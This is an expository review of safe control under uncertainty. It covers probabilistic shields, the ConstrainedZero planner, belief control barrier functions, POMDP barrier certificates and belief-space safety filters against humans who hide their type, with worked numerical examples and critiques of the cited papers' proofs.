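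Many existing probabilistic shields give up both guarantees. A common design, the δ-shield, blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set factor. Heck and colleagues show that the risk increases it permits can add up to more than any overall limit the designer had in mind, and they offer several replacements.

An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices on every path it did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, with each step weighted by the probability of reaching it, and intervenes when the total exceeds what the limit allows. It never blocks an agent that is within the limit. In the coin-toss example, though, the fatal exit in each room adds only $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to the total, so the shield allows it in both rooms, and a robot that always takes the fatal exit always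 fails.

A pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for the other paths. It is strongly safe, but it blocks the fatal exit in both rooms, so the robot cannot use any of the 50% risk that the designer accepted. In the experiments, it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these. A saturated shield is strongly safe, but would no longer be if it allowed any further policy. In the example, one saturated shield allows the fatal exit only in room 1, and another allows it only in room 2. Others split the risk, for instance by letting the robot take the fatal exit with probability up to 0.3 in room 1 and up to 0.7 in room 2. The theory gives no reason to prefer one split to another.

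Heck and colleagues use records of what the agent tries to do to decide which choices the shield allows. They start with the classical shield and go through the recorded choices one by one, adding each only if the worst agent that the shield would then permit is still within the limit. The order matters because a useless choice added early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a better one.

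The shield can also learn while the agent is in use, but it can update only between runs. If it updated during a run, it would allow the fatal exit in whichever room the coin sent the robot to, room 1 or room 2. Each update would look safe by itself, but together they would let the robot fail on every run.

In a drone delivery test with a 20% risk limit, an unshielded agent trained only for reward crashed with probability 24%. The classical shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. A version of the δ-shield allowed all of them, so the risk stayed at 24%. The shield built from records allowed 66% and reduced the risk to exactly 20%. These figures rely on a known model with a finite number of visible states. A belief MDP usually has infinitely many states, so the construction does not carry over directly unless the number of steps is fixed and the actions and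 observations are finite.

Another solution is to give the shield more information. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add safety information to the state and let the agent learn in the enlarged model. This requires the model's safety dynamics to be known. In the coin-toss example, the robot would only need to specify before the toss how to divide the risk between the rooms. The shield could then enforce that division in whichever room came up.

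### ConstrainedZero

Exact execution risk takes too long to compute for large problems, so planners have to estimate it. ConstrainedZero, a planner by Moss and colleagues, does this with a neural network. It adapts the approach of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a trained network with a search through possible futures.

The network's input summarizes the belief by its mean and standard deviation. The network outputs a probability for each action, an estimate of future reward, and an estimate of the probability of failure. The action probabilities guide the search towards promising actions. To train the network, the program runs many simulated episodes and records, for each belief, whether the agent failed at that point or later. It trains the network on these records, runs new episodes with the improved network, and repeats.

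When the agent has to act, it builds a tree of possible futures from its current belief. Each simulated step gives an immediate failure probability $p$, and the network, or the search further down the tree, supplies an estimate $p'$ for the rest of the run. The planner combines them as

$$p + \delta\,(1-p)\,p'$$

where $\delta$ is a factor that can reduce the weight of later failures. The planner averages these values over all visits to get an estimate $F(b,a)$ for each action. The formula looks like the exact recursion, but Moss and colleagues derive it by assuming that failing now and failing later are independent. In the example with two corridors, this is the assumption that gives 0.75 when the true risk is 1.

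Allowing only actions with $F(b,a) \le \Delta$ could rule out every action, so ConstrainedZero gives each belief in the tree its own threshold, which starts at the target $\Delta$. Whenever the search tries an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the threshold rises by $\eta(1-\Delta)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Otherwise it falls by $\eta\Delta$. With a target of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The program also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest risk estimates at that belief, so at least one action is always allowed.

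The search then applies the larger of the target and the adjusted threshold, so its limit is never stricter than the target and may be much looser. If the safest action at some belief has an estimated risk of 30%, the planner will allow it even if the target is lower. A shield with that lower target would block the action and leave the agent with no allowed actions.

Moss and colleagues tested the planner in three simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each. In the first, the agent moves along a line and has to stop near the origin, but it can measure its position well only near a light some distance away. Stopping in the wrong place counts as a failure. The target failure probability was 1%, and the planner failed in 1% of runs. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task with the same target, it never failed. In a carbon-storage task, where any leak counts as a failure, the target was 5% and the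 planner failed in 5% of runs.

The adjustment was essential. With a fixed threshold, the failure rates were 66%, 3% and 69%. Surprisingly, a looser limit made the agent safer. Moss and colleagues' explanation is that a fixed threshold does not account for the outcomes of the agent's actions. The result may also be partly due to how the program applies the limit. It multiplies an action's score by zero if the action is over the threshold, so when every action is over, they all score zero and the search no longer favours the least dangerous one.

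A hundred runs are too few to confirm a 1% failure target, because an agent whose true risk was 3% would still fail at most once about a fifth of the time. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the threshold while using approximate estimates can move the agent away from the target. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) add that the network learns in simulation, so the size of its errors in the real world is unknown. Their planner removes unsafe actions from the search tree and removes those actions' contributions from the tree's averages. If the search stops early, the action it returns is safe according to the part of the tree built so far.

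### Separating safety from the search

ConstrainedZero uses one search to pursue the goal, gather information and limit the risk. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, argue that these tasks need to run at different speeds. Avoiding a collision may require corrections many times a second, while a detour to get a better position estimate only helps over a longer period. They consider reach-avoid problems, in which a robot must reach a goal region and stay out of a forbidden one, and split the work among three controllers.

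One controller steers the robot's estimated position towards the goal. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, steers the robot to places where its observations will reduce its uncertainty. The last, a safety filter, makes the smallest change to the proposed movement that keeps the risk within the limit. It represents the belief with thousands of samples, as a particle filter does. For a limit of 1%, it keeps slightly more than 99% of the samples out of the forbidden region for the whole interval until the next measurement.

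That gives a limit for each interval, and Vahs and colleagues extend it to the whole run. If the robot stays safe with probability at least $1-\bar\delta$ in each of $M$ intervals, they put the probability of staying safe throughout at no less than

$$(1-\bar\delta)^M$$

This multiplication is valid if the risk in each interval, given survival of the earlier ones, is at most $\bar\delta$. The plan with two corridors would violate this condition. The proof also assumes that the samples are independent draws from the true belief, that the filter can always find a suitable correction, and that no measurement suddenly shifts the belief into the forbidden region.

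To get a whole-run risk of at most $\delta$, the designer should set $\bar\delta = 1-(1-\delta)^{1/M}$. For a 5% risk over 50 measurements, this is about 0.1% per interval. The paper prints the formula as $1-\delta^{1/M}$, which would give 5.8% per interval and guarantee only a 5% chance of staying safe.

In two simulated tasks with 100 runs each, the robot reached the goal safely in 99% and 95% of runs. In the first task, the robot could measure its position best at the edge of the forbidden region. It reached the goal safely in only 3% of runs in that task without the safety filter, and in 51% without the controller that gathers information. The best tree-search planner succeeded in 56% of runs in the first task and none in the second. However, the tree-search planners limit expected cost, which is a different problem from the one the three controllers were built to solve.

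In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. Its initial uncertainty was so large that it would not move under a 1% limit per interval, so Vahs and colleagues raised the limit to 10%. This lowers the guaranteed probability of staying safe over a full run of 50 measurements to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. In the simulations, the robot stayed out of the forbidden region in up to 97% of runs.

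## How do barrier functions keep a belief inside a safe set?

A planner that searches through possible futures may be too slow for a moving robot. A barrier function replaces the search with a quick comparison of how close the system currently is to the edge of its safe set and how fast it is approaching that edge. Control engineers first used barrier functions on systems whose state they could measure, and several groups have since applied them to beliefs.

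### A barrier on a known state

Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at the 2-metre mark, and its controller sets the speed $u$. At position $x$ the remaining distance is $h(x) = 2 - x$, and the safe set contains every position where $h(x) \ge 0$. The barrier condition limits how fast $h$ may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$. As the robot nears the wall, $h$ gets smaller and the permitted speed falls with it. If the condition always holds, $h$ never drops below $h(0)\,e^{-t}$, which stays above zero, so the robot never hits the wall. In this example $\dot h = -u$, and the condition becomes $u \le 2 - x$. The robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away and 0.1 metres per second at 10 centimetres.

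The safety filter takes the proposed speed $u_{\text{ref}}$ and finds the closest speed that meets the condition:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\, (u - u_{\text{ref}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -h$$

At a distance of 1 metre, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.6 unchanged and reduces a proposed speed of 1.5 to 1. For a robot with several motors, the filter still minimises a squared difference under constraints that are linear in the controls. This is a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one in about a millisecond. If the robot controls its acceleration instead of its speed, the control does not appear in $\dot h$, so the filter uses a similar condition on the second derivative of $h$.

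### From a position to a belief

When the robot has only an estimate of its position, some barrier methods, such as the one in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), assume a hard bound on the estimation error. A Kalman filter gives no such bound. Its estimate is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and some of that curve always lies beyond the wall, so the designer has to permit some risk $\delta$.

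The probability that the robot is on the safe side of the wall is $\Phi\big((2-\mu)/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $y$. This is at least $1-\delta$ exactly when $(2-\mu)/\sigma \ge z$, where $z$ is the normal quantile for the permitted risk, defined by $\Phi(z) = 1-\delta$. The safe set of beliefs is therefore

$$h_b(\mu,\sigma) = 2 - \mu - z\sigma \ge 0$$

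The estimated distance from the wall must be at least $z$ standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and a permitted risk of 1%, $z$ is 2.33 and the margin is 0.70 metres, so the estimated position may go no further than 1.30 metres. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises $z$ to 3.09 and the margin to 0.93 metres. This tenfold reduction in risk adds only 23 centimetres to the margin because a normal distribution has thin tails. The margin will be too small if the real errors have thicker tails, as they may, or if the filter underestimates its standard deviation.

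Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, use this margin as a barrier function. For a flat boundary in any number of dimensions, where the safe states satisfy $\alpha^T x \ge \beta$ and the belief has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, it is

$$h_b = \alpha^T\mu - \beta - z\sqrt{\alpha^T \Sigma\, \alpha}$$

The general formula in the paper is correct, but its one-dimensional example has a plus sign before the margin. With the numbers above, that would let the estimate go 0.70 metres past the wall.

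### Motion between measurements

To apply the barrier condition to $h_b$, the filter has to predict how the belief will change. Vahs and colleagues use an extended Kalman filter, which handles curved motion by treating it as straight near the current estimate. Between measurements, the mean follows the robot's equations of motion, $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, and the covariance changes as the motion stretches or squeezes it and as noise accumulates:

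$$\dot\mu = f(\mu) + g(\mu)\,u, \qquad \dot\Sigma = A\Sigma + \Sigma A^T + Q$$

The matrix $A$ is the slope of the motion model at the current mean, and $Q$ is the motion noise. These equations are deterministic because the noise enters only through the growth of the covariance. The control must satisfy $\dot h_b \ge -h_b$, as before.

For the robot on the line, $A$ is zero. If motion noise adds 0.01 square metres of variance per second, then at a standard deviation of 0.3 metres the required margin grows by about 0.04 metres per second, and the condition becomes

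$$u \le h_b - 0.04$$

A robot that estimates it is 1 metre from the wall may approach at only 0.26 metres per second, compared with 1 metre per second if it knew the distance exactly. When the estimate reaches the edge of the safe set, $h_b$ is zero and the robot has to back away at 0.04 metres per second, because its growing uncertainty would otherwise carry the belief out of the set.

Vahs and colleagues prove that if the belief starts in the safe set and the control always meets the barrier condition, the belief stays in the set until the next measurement. The computation stays small even when the belief has many dimensions, because the optimisation only chooses the controls. For example, a quadrotor with 12 state variables has a belief with 90 dimensions but only four controls.

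### The jump when a measurement arrives

A measurement changes the belief instantly, and the robot cannot choose the result. The measurement narrows the belief, which reduces the required margin, but it also moves the mean, possibly towards the wall.

Vahs and colleagues give an example with a prior variance of 0.3, a sensor variance of 0.1 and a permitted risk of 1%. The required margin from the wall is 1.27 metres before the sensor reading and 0.64 metres after it, so a robot that was at the edge of the safe set gains 0.64 metres of room. The reading also shifts the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.47 metres. There is a 9% chance that the mean shifts more than 0.64 metres towards the wall, which takes the belief out of the safe set.

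If the model is right, the computed risk averaged over all possible readings is still 1% just after the measurement, so the robot does not have a 9% chance of hitting the wall. The average can rise later because a robot with a reassuring reading may move closer until its risk is back at 1%, while a robot with an alarming reading is still above 1% and backing away. The barrier condition brings a belief that has left the safe set back towards it, but the robot may hit the wall before the belief returns.

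The designer can make such exits rarer by shrinking the safe set with a buffer, so that the belief remains in the original set after a measurement with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In the example, lowering the exit probability from 9% to 1% requires a 0.47-metre buffer, so the robot must stay at least 1.74 metres from the wall before each measurement.

### Simulations and quadrotor flights

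Vahs and colleagues first simulated a wheeled robot that drives around a circular obstacle and measures its state ten times a second. The permitted risk was 1%. They compared their filter with an earlier barrier method, which assumes continuous measurements and a bounded error, and with a controller that plans 40 steps ahead under a chance constraint. They ran each controller 100 times.

| Controller | Collisions | Computing time per step | Time to reach the goal |
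|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier with bounded error | 3 | 0.8 ms | 4.0 s |
| Planning ahead | 3 | 350 ms | 3.4 s |
| Belief barrier, no buffer | 1 | 0.8 ms | 4.1 s |
| Belief barrier with buffer | 0 | 1.7 ms | 4.2 s |

The planner reached the goal sooner and with less than half the control effort, but its optimisation sometimes had no solution, and it then had to relax the safety constraint.

The researchers then flew a small quadrotor through a U-shaped corridor in which the noise and frequency of its position readings varied between sections. The permitted collision risk was 5%. An ordinary barrier on the estimated position did not meet the safety specification, while all 20 flights with the belief barrier avoided collisions. Twenty flights without a collision are weak evidence for a 5% limit, since a drone that collided in 5% of its flights would still achieve this about 36% of the time. The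 team had also added the sensor noise to accurate motion-capture data, so the filter's noise model was correct by design.

The drone's caution slowed it near an obstacle in the last part of the corridor. It never went through the narrow gap on the right, which was too risky given its uncertainty. It stopped, then took 5 to 10 seconds to edge around the left side.

In another test, closer to real conditions, a fan blew on the drone, an optical sensor measured only its velocity, and a person with a gamepad tried to steer it out of a box. Without position readings, uncertainty about the drone's position kept growing, and the filter moved the drone steadily towards the middle of the box. The drone stayed inside throughout the reported flight.

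That flight could not have continued indefinitely, because with a 5% limit for each wall, the margins from opposite walls meet once the standard deviation reaches about 30% of the box's width. Beyond that point, no estimated position satisfies both constraints. The definition of a belief barrier requires that a suitable control always exist, so a designer has to check that one does before relying on the theorem.

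### Beliefs that are not bell-shaped

In *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces*, Vahs and Tumova (2023) build a barrier function on a particle filter to handle beliefs that a Gaussian describes poorly. The controller predicts how all the particles would move under the same command.

Their barrier uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here means the average clearance from danger over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. With 1,000 particles and $\alpha = 0.2$, that is the average clearance of the 200 worst particles. Requiring this average to be non-negative is stricter than limiting the probability of a violation to $\alpha$, because the average also depends on how severe the violations are. For the Gaussian robot with a 1% limit, this requirement would raise the margin from 0.70 to 0.80 metres.

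A finite sample may miss the worst cases, so Vahs and Tumova replace the sample average with a lower bound that holds with a chosen confidence. They tested this on a problem where they could calculate the true value. The sample average overstated the clearance every time with 100 particles and 54% of the time with 5,000. The lower bound never overstated it.

They also simulated a robot that starts with a belief split into two clusters and measures its distance from a single antenna once a second. In 100 runs, a barrier that used the mean of the particles allowed 46 collisions, and one that used the most likely particle allowed 42. The CVaR barrier allowed 2 collisions at $\alpha = 0.2$ and none at $\alpha = 0.05$. A barrier built on a worst-case error bound also allowed none, but it kept the robot much further from the obstacle. In a hardware test with a lidar-guided robot, most of the particles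 stayed out of a forbidden area after a sensor failure, but the researchers had no record of the robot's true position.

The proof assumes that a measurement never pushes the belief out of the safe set. Vahs and Tumova describe this as ruling out extreme outliers, such as all the particles collapsing onto the worst one. But in the Gaussian example above, an ordinary measurement had a 9% chance of pushing the belief out, so the assumption rules out more than extreme outliers.

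Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* by deriving an explicit condition under which measurement updates preserve safety. Their particles represent an unknown and changing number of moving objects around the robot, and they tested the method in simulation and underwater. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also uses a belief about a moving object, and its barrier tolerates a limited error in the object's distribution.

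### Barrier certificates for POMDPs

In a POMDP with finitely many states, the belief jumps at every step. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, treat Bayes' rule as a switched system, which is a system that changes according to one of several rules. Each action $a$ selects a rule $f_a$, and the observation $o$ is an input to it:

$$b_t = f_a(b_{t-1}, o_t)$$

They call a belief unsafe if it gives the unsafe states a total probability above a limit $\lambda$. To prove that the belief is not unsafe at time $\tau$, they look for a barrier certificate, a function $B(t,b)$ that meets three conditions:

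- $B(0,b_0) < 0$ for every possible initial belief;
- $B(\tau,b) > 0$ for every unsafe belief;
- $B(t, f_a(b,o)) \le B(t-1,b)$ for every action, observation, belief and time step up to $\tau$.

The function starts below zero and never increases, so it cannot be positive at time $\tau$. The belief therefore cannot be unsafe at that time. This sign convention is the opposite of the one for $h$, which is positive inside the safe set.

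This proof covers every sequence of observations, so an agent cannot offset a dangerous belief after one reading with a safe belief after another, as the rover did in the cave. But the certificate must also cover readings that almost never occur. In the corridor, no certificate can prove that the belief in "blocked" stays at or below 0.9 while the robot is allowed to look, because a single "blocked" reading raises it from 0.5 to 0.95.

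Ahmadi and colleagues search for a certificate among polynomials. Bayes' rule divides one linear expression in the belief by another, so multiplying by a power of the positive denominator turns each condition into a requirement that some polynomial be non-negative. That is hard to check directly, so they try to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which standard optimisation software can search for. For example, $b^2 - b + 0.5$ equals $(b-0.5)^2 + 0.5^2$, which can't be negative.

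A failed search does not prove that the system is unsafe, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, and a certificate may need a higher degree than the one tried. Ahmadi and colleagues use a related method to find which beliefs are reachable in a model of online advertising, where the hidden state is a viewer's level of interest. With functions of degree one, they could not rule out that the advertiser would become certain of high interest, but with degree three they could.

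For agents with a fixed policy, the paper divides the belief space into regions and searches for a separate function in each. This version of the theorem has a gap. It requires that each function not increase while the belief is in its own region, but it doesn't relate one region's function to the next. When the belief crosses into a new region, that region's function may already be positive, and the proof then fails. Requiring the new function to be no larger than the old one at each crossing would fix this. The paper's machine teaching example, which compares how quickly two algorithms guide a learner to a target, relies on the theorem without this condition.

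A certificate takes a lot of computing before the agent starts. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, check actions one at a time while the agent runs. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is non-negative on safe beliefs, and an action passes if

$$h(b_{t+1}) - h(b_t) \ge -\alpha\big(h(b_t)\big)$$

where $\alpha(r)$ is an increasing function that is zero at $r = 0$ and less than $r$ for every positive $r$. If $\alpha(r) = 0.2r$, for instance, $h$ may lose at most a fifth of its value in a step. When the planned action fails the test, the filter chooses the passing action whose immediate reward is closest to the planned one.

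In a simulation, a drone and two ground robots searched for a sample, and one ground robot had to enter passable terrain with 95% probability at each move. Under the original plan, the robot reached the sample but broke this requirement. With the filter, it took a longer route and still reached the sample.

The published algorithm uses the current observation to compute the next belief for each candidate action. The actual next belief depends on the observation that follows the action, so it may differ from the computed one. To get the theorem's guarantee, the filter would have to test each action against every observation that could follow it.

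### When moving changes how well the robot sees

The quadrotor's filter assumes that the sensor noise does not depend on the drone's state. Camera-based systems often make larger errors in some positions than in others. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, model this by letting part of the error grow with the measured quantity:

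$$\text{reading} = (1+p)\,\ell(x) + v$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is what a perfect sensor would report, and $p$ and $v$ are random errors. If $p$ averages 0.1, the sensor reads about 10% too high. If $p$ also varies, the readings get noisier as $\ell(x)$ grows. Walia and colleagues use a generalised Kalman filter that corrects for the average error and gives less weight to readings with higher expected noise. The barrier on the belief stays almost the same.

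In their first simulation, a robot heads for position 6 but must not pass 5. Both the standard filter and the generalised one kept it within the limit. The standard filter stopped the robot at 4.64, while the generalised filter let it reach 4.96. The standard filter was safe here only because the sensor readings were too high, which made the robot seem closer to the limit than it was. If the sensor had read 10% too low, the same filter could have let the robot go to about 5.5 while estimating that it was still within the limit.

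In the second simulation, a vehicle followed a wavy path while measuring only its sideways position. With the standard filter, about 14% of runs failed, and the vehicle never recovered in them. The standard filter reported less than half as much total variance as the generalised one, even though its tracking errors were about ten times as large. No runs failed with the generalised filter, but the simulated sensor followed exactly the noise model that this filter assumes.

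Even the generalised filter does not account for future changes in measurement quality. Its condition on the control covers only motion between measurements, and the filter uses the noise model only when a reading arrives. It therefore will not steer the robot towards a place with better readings, or slow it down because the next readings will be worse.

### Risk at each moment and risk over a run

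Like a per-step limit, a belief barrier does not cap the risk over a whole run. That risk depends on how the position error changes over time. Suppose a drone hovers for a minute with a 1% risk at every moment, which satisfies the barrier condition. If its position error stays the same throughout, the risk for the minute is also 1%. If the error changes independently every second, the risk for the minute is about 45%.

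The buffer against bad measurements has the same limitation. If it keeps the belief in the safe set with 99% probability at each measurement, it guarantees at best a 67% chance that the belief stays there for 40 measurements, which take four seconds in the wheeled-robot simulation.

The current belief is not enough to compute the risk over a run. If a drone has crossed a forbidden area and left it, its current position is safe but the run has failed. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, explain that the belief must also track whether the system has stayed safe so far.

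Yaghoubi, Fainekos and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions*, do limit the probability of entering the unsafe set at any time within a fixed window. They choose an error size $\epsilon$ that the Kalman filter exceeds with probability at most $p_e$, and enlarge the unsafe set to allow for errors of that size. If the estimate enters the enlarged set with probability at most $\hat p$ as long as the error stays within $\epsilon$, the total risk is at most

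$$p_e + (1-p_e)\,\hat p$$

If the total is 10% and $p_e$ is 1%, the barrier must limit $\hat p$ to about 9.1%. The proof assumes continuous measurements, a small initial error and low noise.

Yaghoubi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car changing lanes among 15 others, with a 10% limit over a window of one time unit. The computed bound exceeded 10% at two instants, when no available control could meet the limit. Their choice of $p_e$ also has a problem. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 because the error was below 0.5 in more than 99% of the simulated data, but the proof requires that the error stay at or below 0.5 throughout the run in 99% of runs. The first condition doesn't guarantee the second, because errors that are rare at any one moment may still occur at some point in most runs.

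All these proofs also assume the filter's distribution is correct. Vahs, Pek and Tumova acknowledge that an extended Kalman filter's bell curve only approximates the true belief when the motion or the sensor is nonlinear, and leave the mismatch to future work. The correction in the particle version covers only the error from having too few particles. The correction assumes the particles are independent draws from the true distribution, but they are not independent, because a particle filter copies its more likely particles at each measurement. If the motion or sensor model is wrong, adding more particles only brings the filter closer to the wrong distribution.

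## May a safety filter count on what it will learn later?

A belief barrier accounts for nothing beyond the next measurement, although a designer can often predict how a robot's uncertainty will change after that. A car at a blind junction, for example, will soon have a view of the side road. If its safety filter assumes that the view never improves, the car must drive as though a hidden vehicle could stay hidden until impact. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, let the car be less cautious by accounting for its ability to avoid other road users once it detects them.

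A filter can also plan for its information getting worse. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) simulate a car that measures its position from a beacon, with noise that grows with distance. Their filter computes in advance how the car's position estimate and its covariance could change, and prepares for the most harmful measurement within three standard deviations of the expected one. The car had no collisions in 2,000 runs past an obstacle. A fixed margin wide enough for the greatest uncertainty also prevented every collision, but it overrode the controller in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for their filter. The belief barrier of Vahs and colleagues allowed collisions in 1.2% of runs. As with that barrier, the filter's guarantee holds at each moment, not over a whole run, and assumes that the covariance is correct.

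### Pedestrian or Segway rider?

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to uncertainty about other people. In its main example, a car approaches a human who is crossing the road either on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter. In the model, a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second towards the car's left or right. A Segway rider can move at up to 8 metres per second to the right but cannot move left.

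A filter that does not account for what it may later learn about a person's type must guard against both a pedestrian and a Segway rider at every future step. It therefore plans for someone who can dart left like a pedestrian and then right like a Segway rider, although neither type in the model can do both. This makes the car wait when it could have passed safely.

The alternative is the belief-space safety filter, or BeliefSF. It builds on a standard method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between the car and the human. Let $x$ be the physical state, and let $g(x)$ be a safety margin that is negative if the car has hit the human or left the road. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur if the car plays as well as possible and the human does as much harm as possible:

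$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{w \in W}\ V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

Here $u$ is the car's action, $w$ is the human's action, $W$ is the set of actions open to the human, and $f$ gives the next state. If $V(x) \ge 0$, the car can stay safe whatever the human does. The filter allows the car's planned action if $V$ stays above a chosen level afterward, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

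BeliefSF plays the game over the physical state and the belief together, $z = (x,b)$:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{w \in \widehat W(z)}\ V\big(F(z,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

The function $F$ moves the car and the human and also updates the belief after seeing the human's action. The set $\widehat W(z)$ contains the actions of every type whose probability under the belief is at least a threshold $\tau$:

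$$\widehat W(z) = \bigcup_{\theta\,:\ b(\theta) \ge \tau} W_\theta(x)$$

where $W_\theta(x)$ is the set of actions open to type $\theta$. With a threshold of zero, no type ever drops out, and BeliefSF is as cautious as the ordinary filter.

Suppose the car starts with a belief of 0.5 in each type and the threshold is 0.2. The car models each type's speed as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, centred on the middle of that type's range, which is 0 for a pedestrian and 4 metres per second to the right for a Segway rider. If the human stands still for one step, the belief in "Segway" falls to 0.12. Because this is below the threshold, the filter then prepares for a move to the right of at most 2 metres per second instead of 8.

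The filter can account for future learning in advance because $F$ includes the belief update, so the value already reflects what each possible move would reveal. The car can enter a situation while still unsure of the human's type, as long as it will have time to react once the human's behaviour makes the type clear. The game also accounts for the fact that a type that has dropped out returns as soon as its probability recovers.

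### An opponent that hides its type

The human in this game does as much harm as possible, which can include misleading the car. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated adversary, which learned to keep the car's belief close to uniform. In the example above, a human who moves right at 2 metres per second reveals nothing, because that speed is equally far from the centres of both curves.

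In one simulated run, the adversary was a pedestrian who alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements for the first 4.4 seconds. The car then turned left, and the human moved left to block it. Only a pedestrian can do that, so the car's belief that the human was on a Segway collapsed. A pedestrian cannot move right quickly, so the car turned right and passed in front. This feint follows from the game rather than from explicit programming, because a detour can be worthwhile if it forces the human to reveal their type.

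How long someone can stay ambiguous depends on how different the types are. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, compute which beliefs a robot's learning algorithm could reach and how quickly. In an example from *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019), a robot starts out 90% sure that a person walks at random, when the person is in fact heading straight ahead. The robot needs 3.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth if the person's steps are as informative as possible, and 11.2 seconds if the person keeps veering by 15 degrees.

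### The Inference Hypothesis

The safety proof for BeliefSF assumes what Hu and colleagues call the Inference Hypothesis. At every step, the belief must give a probability of at least $\tau$ to some type that could take the human's next action $w_t$, that is, $w_t \in \widehat W(z_t)$. If this holds and the computed value function is exact, a car that starts with $V(z) \ge 0$ can stay safe.

The hypothesis does not require the belief to be right about the type. If the car mistakes a pedestrian for a Segway rider and the pedestrian walks slowly to the right, that action is still in the set. But the hypothesis can fail without any deception. In the example above, a Segway rider could have stood still for a step. If the rider then sets off at 4 metres per second, the filter had just excluded that action. The new observation returns the belief to 0.5, and the filter puts the Segway movements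 back in the set, but the car may already be passing in front of the rider.

Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version with five dimensions, small enough to solve the game accurately on a grid. In 1,000 trials in which the hypothesis held, neither BeliefSF nor the ordinary filter failed, and BeliefSF finished in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary filter. A car that treated the most probable type as certain finished in 4.5 seconds but failed in 11% of trials. When the human could also take actions from types with a probability as low as 0.05, BeliefSF failed in 3.3% of trials and the ordinary filter still had no failures.

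The full example has 18 dimensions: seven for the car and the human, two for the belief about the human's type, and nine for the belief about where the human is heading. That is too many for a grid, so neural networks approximate the solution. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) reports that BeliefSF was safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials against an adversary, compared with 77.7% for a filter on the physical state alone. These numbers match those from a 2023 experiment in which the simulator forced the adversary to obey the Inference Hypothesis. Hu and colleagues also tested three other kinds of simulated human. Each cell in the table gives the share of trials that ended in failure, then the share in which the car finished safely within 10 seconds.

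| Simulated human | BeliefSF | Physical-state filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary forced to obey the hypothesis | 5.7%, 94.1% | 22.3%, 15.4% |
| Same adversary, free to break it | 36.4%, 63.6% | 8.1%, 15.6% |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 1.0%, 98.5% | 7.4%, 18.8% |
| Person heading for a goal, with some randomness | 0.5%, 99.3% | 5.2%, 45.5% |

When the adversary could break the hypothesis, BeliefSF became far more dangerous than the physical-state filter, though the latter rarely let the car finish. The physical-state filter's failures in the other rows probably come largely from the neural approximation, since it never failed in the version solved on a grid.

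BeliefSF can sometimes recover after its hypothesis is violated. In one run, Hu and colleagues gave the car a prior of 0.92 that the human would not cross, and the human later made a move that the filter had excluded. The belief updated quickly enough for the car to avoid a collision. In the same scenario, the car crashed under two less cautious methods, and under the physical-state filter it stopped and never got past.

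### Certifying the filter where inference works

Hu's 2026 paper drops the Inference Hypothesis and estimates the risk from simulations instead. The method uses conformal prediction, which here amounts to counting failures in random runs and adding a statistical allowance. The basic version works as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 random starting points, each a physical state plus a belief, from the region where the learned value is at least 0.1.
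2. Simulate 10 seconds from each one, with the filter controlling the car and a trained adversary controlling the human.
3. Count the runs in which the car hits the human or leaves the road, and call this number $k$.
4. Find the smallest failure probability $\epsilon$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{20000}{i}\, \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{20000-i} \le 10^{-5}$$

The sum is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure probability is $\epsilon$. A filter with a higher failure probability would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing so few failures. The simulations produced 438 failures, or 2.19%, which gives a certified safety level of 97.34%. Unlike a belief barrier's guarantee, this one covers the whole 10 seconds.

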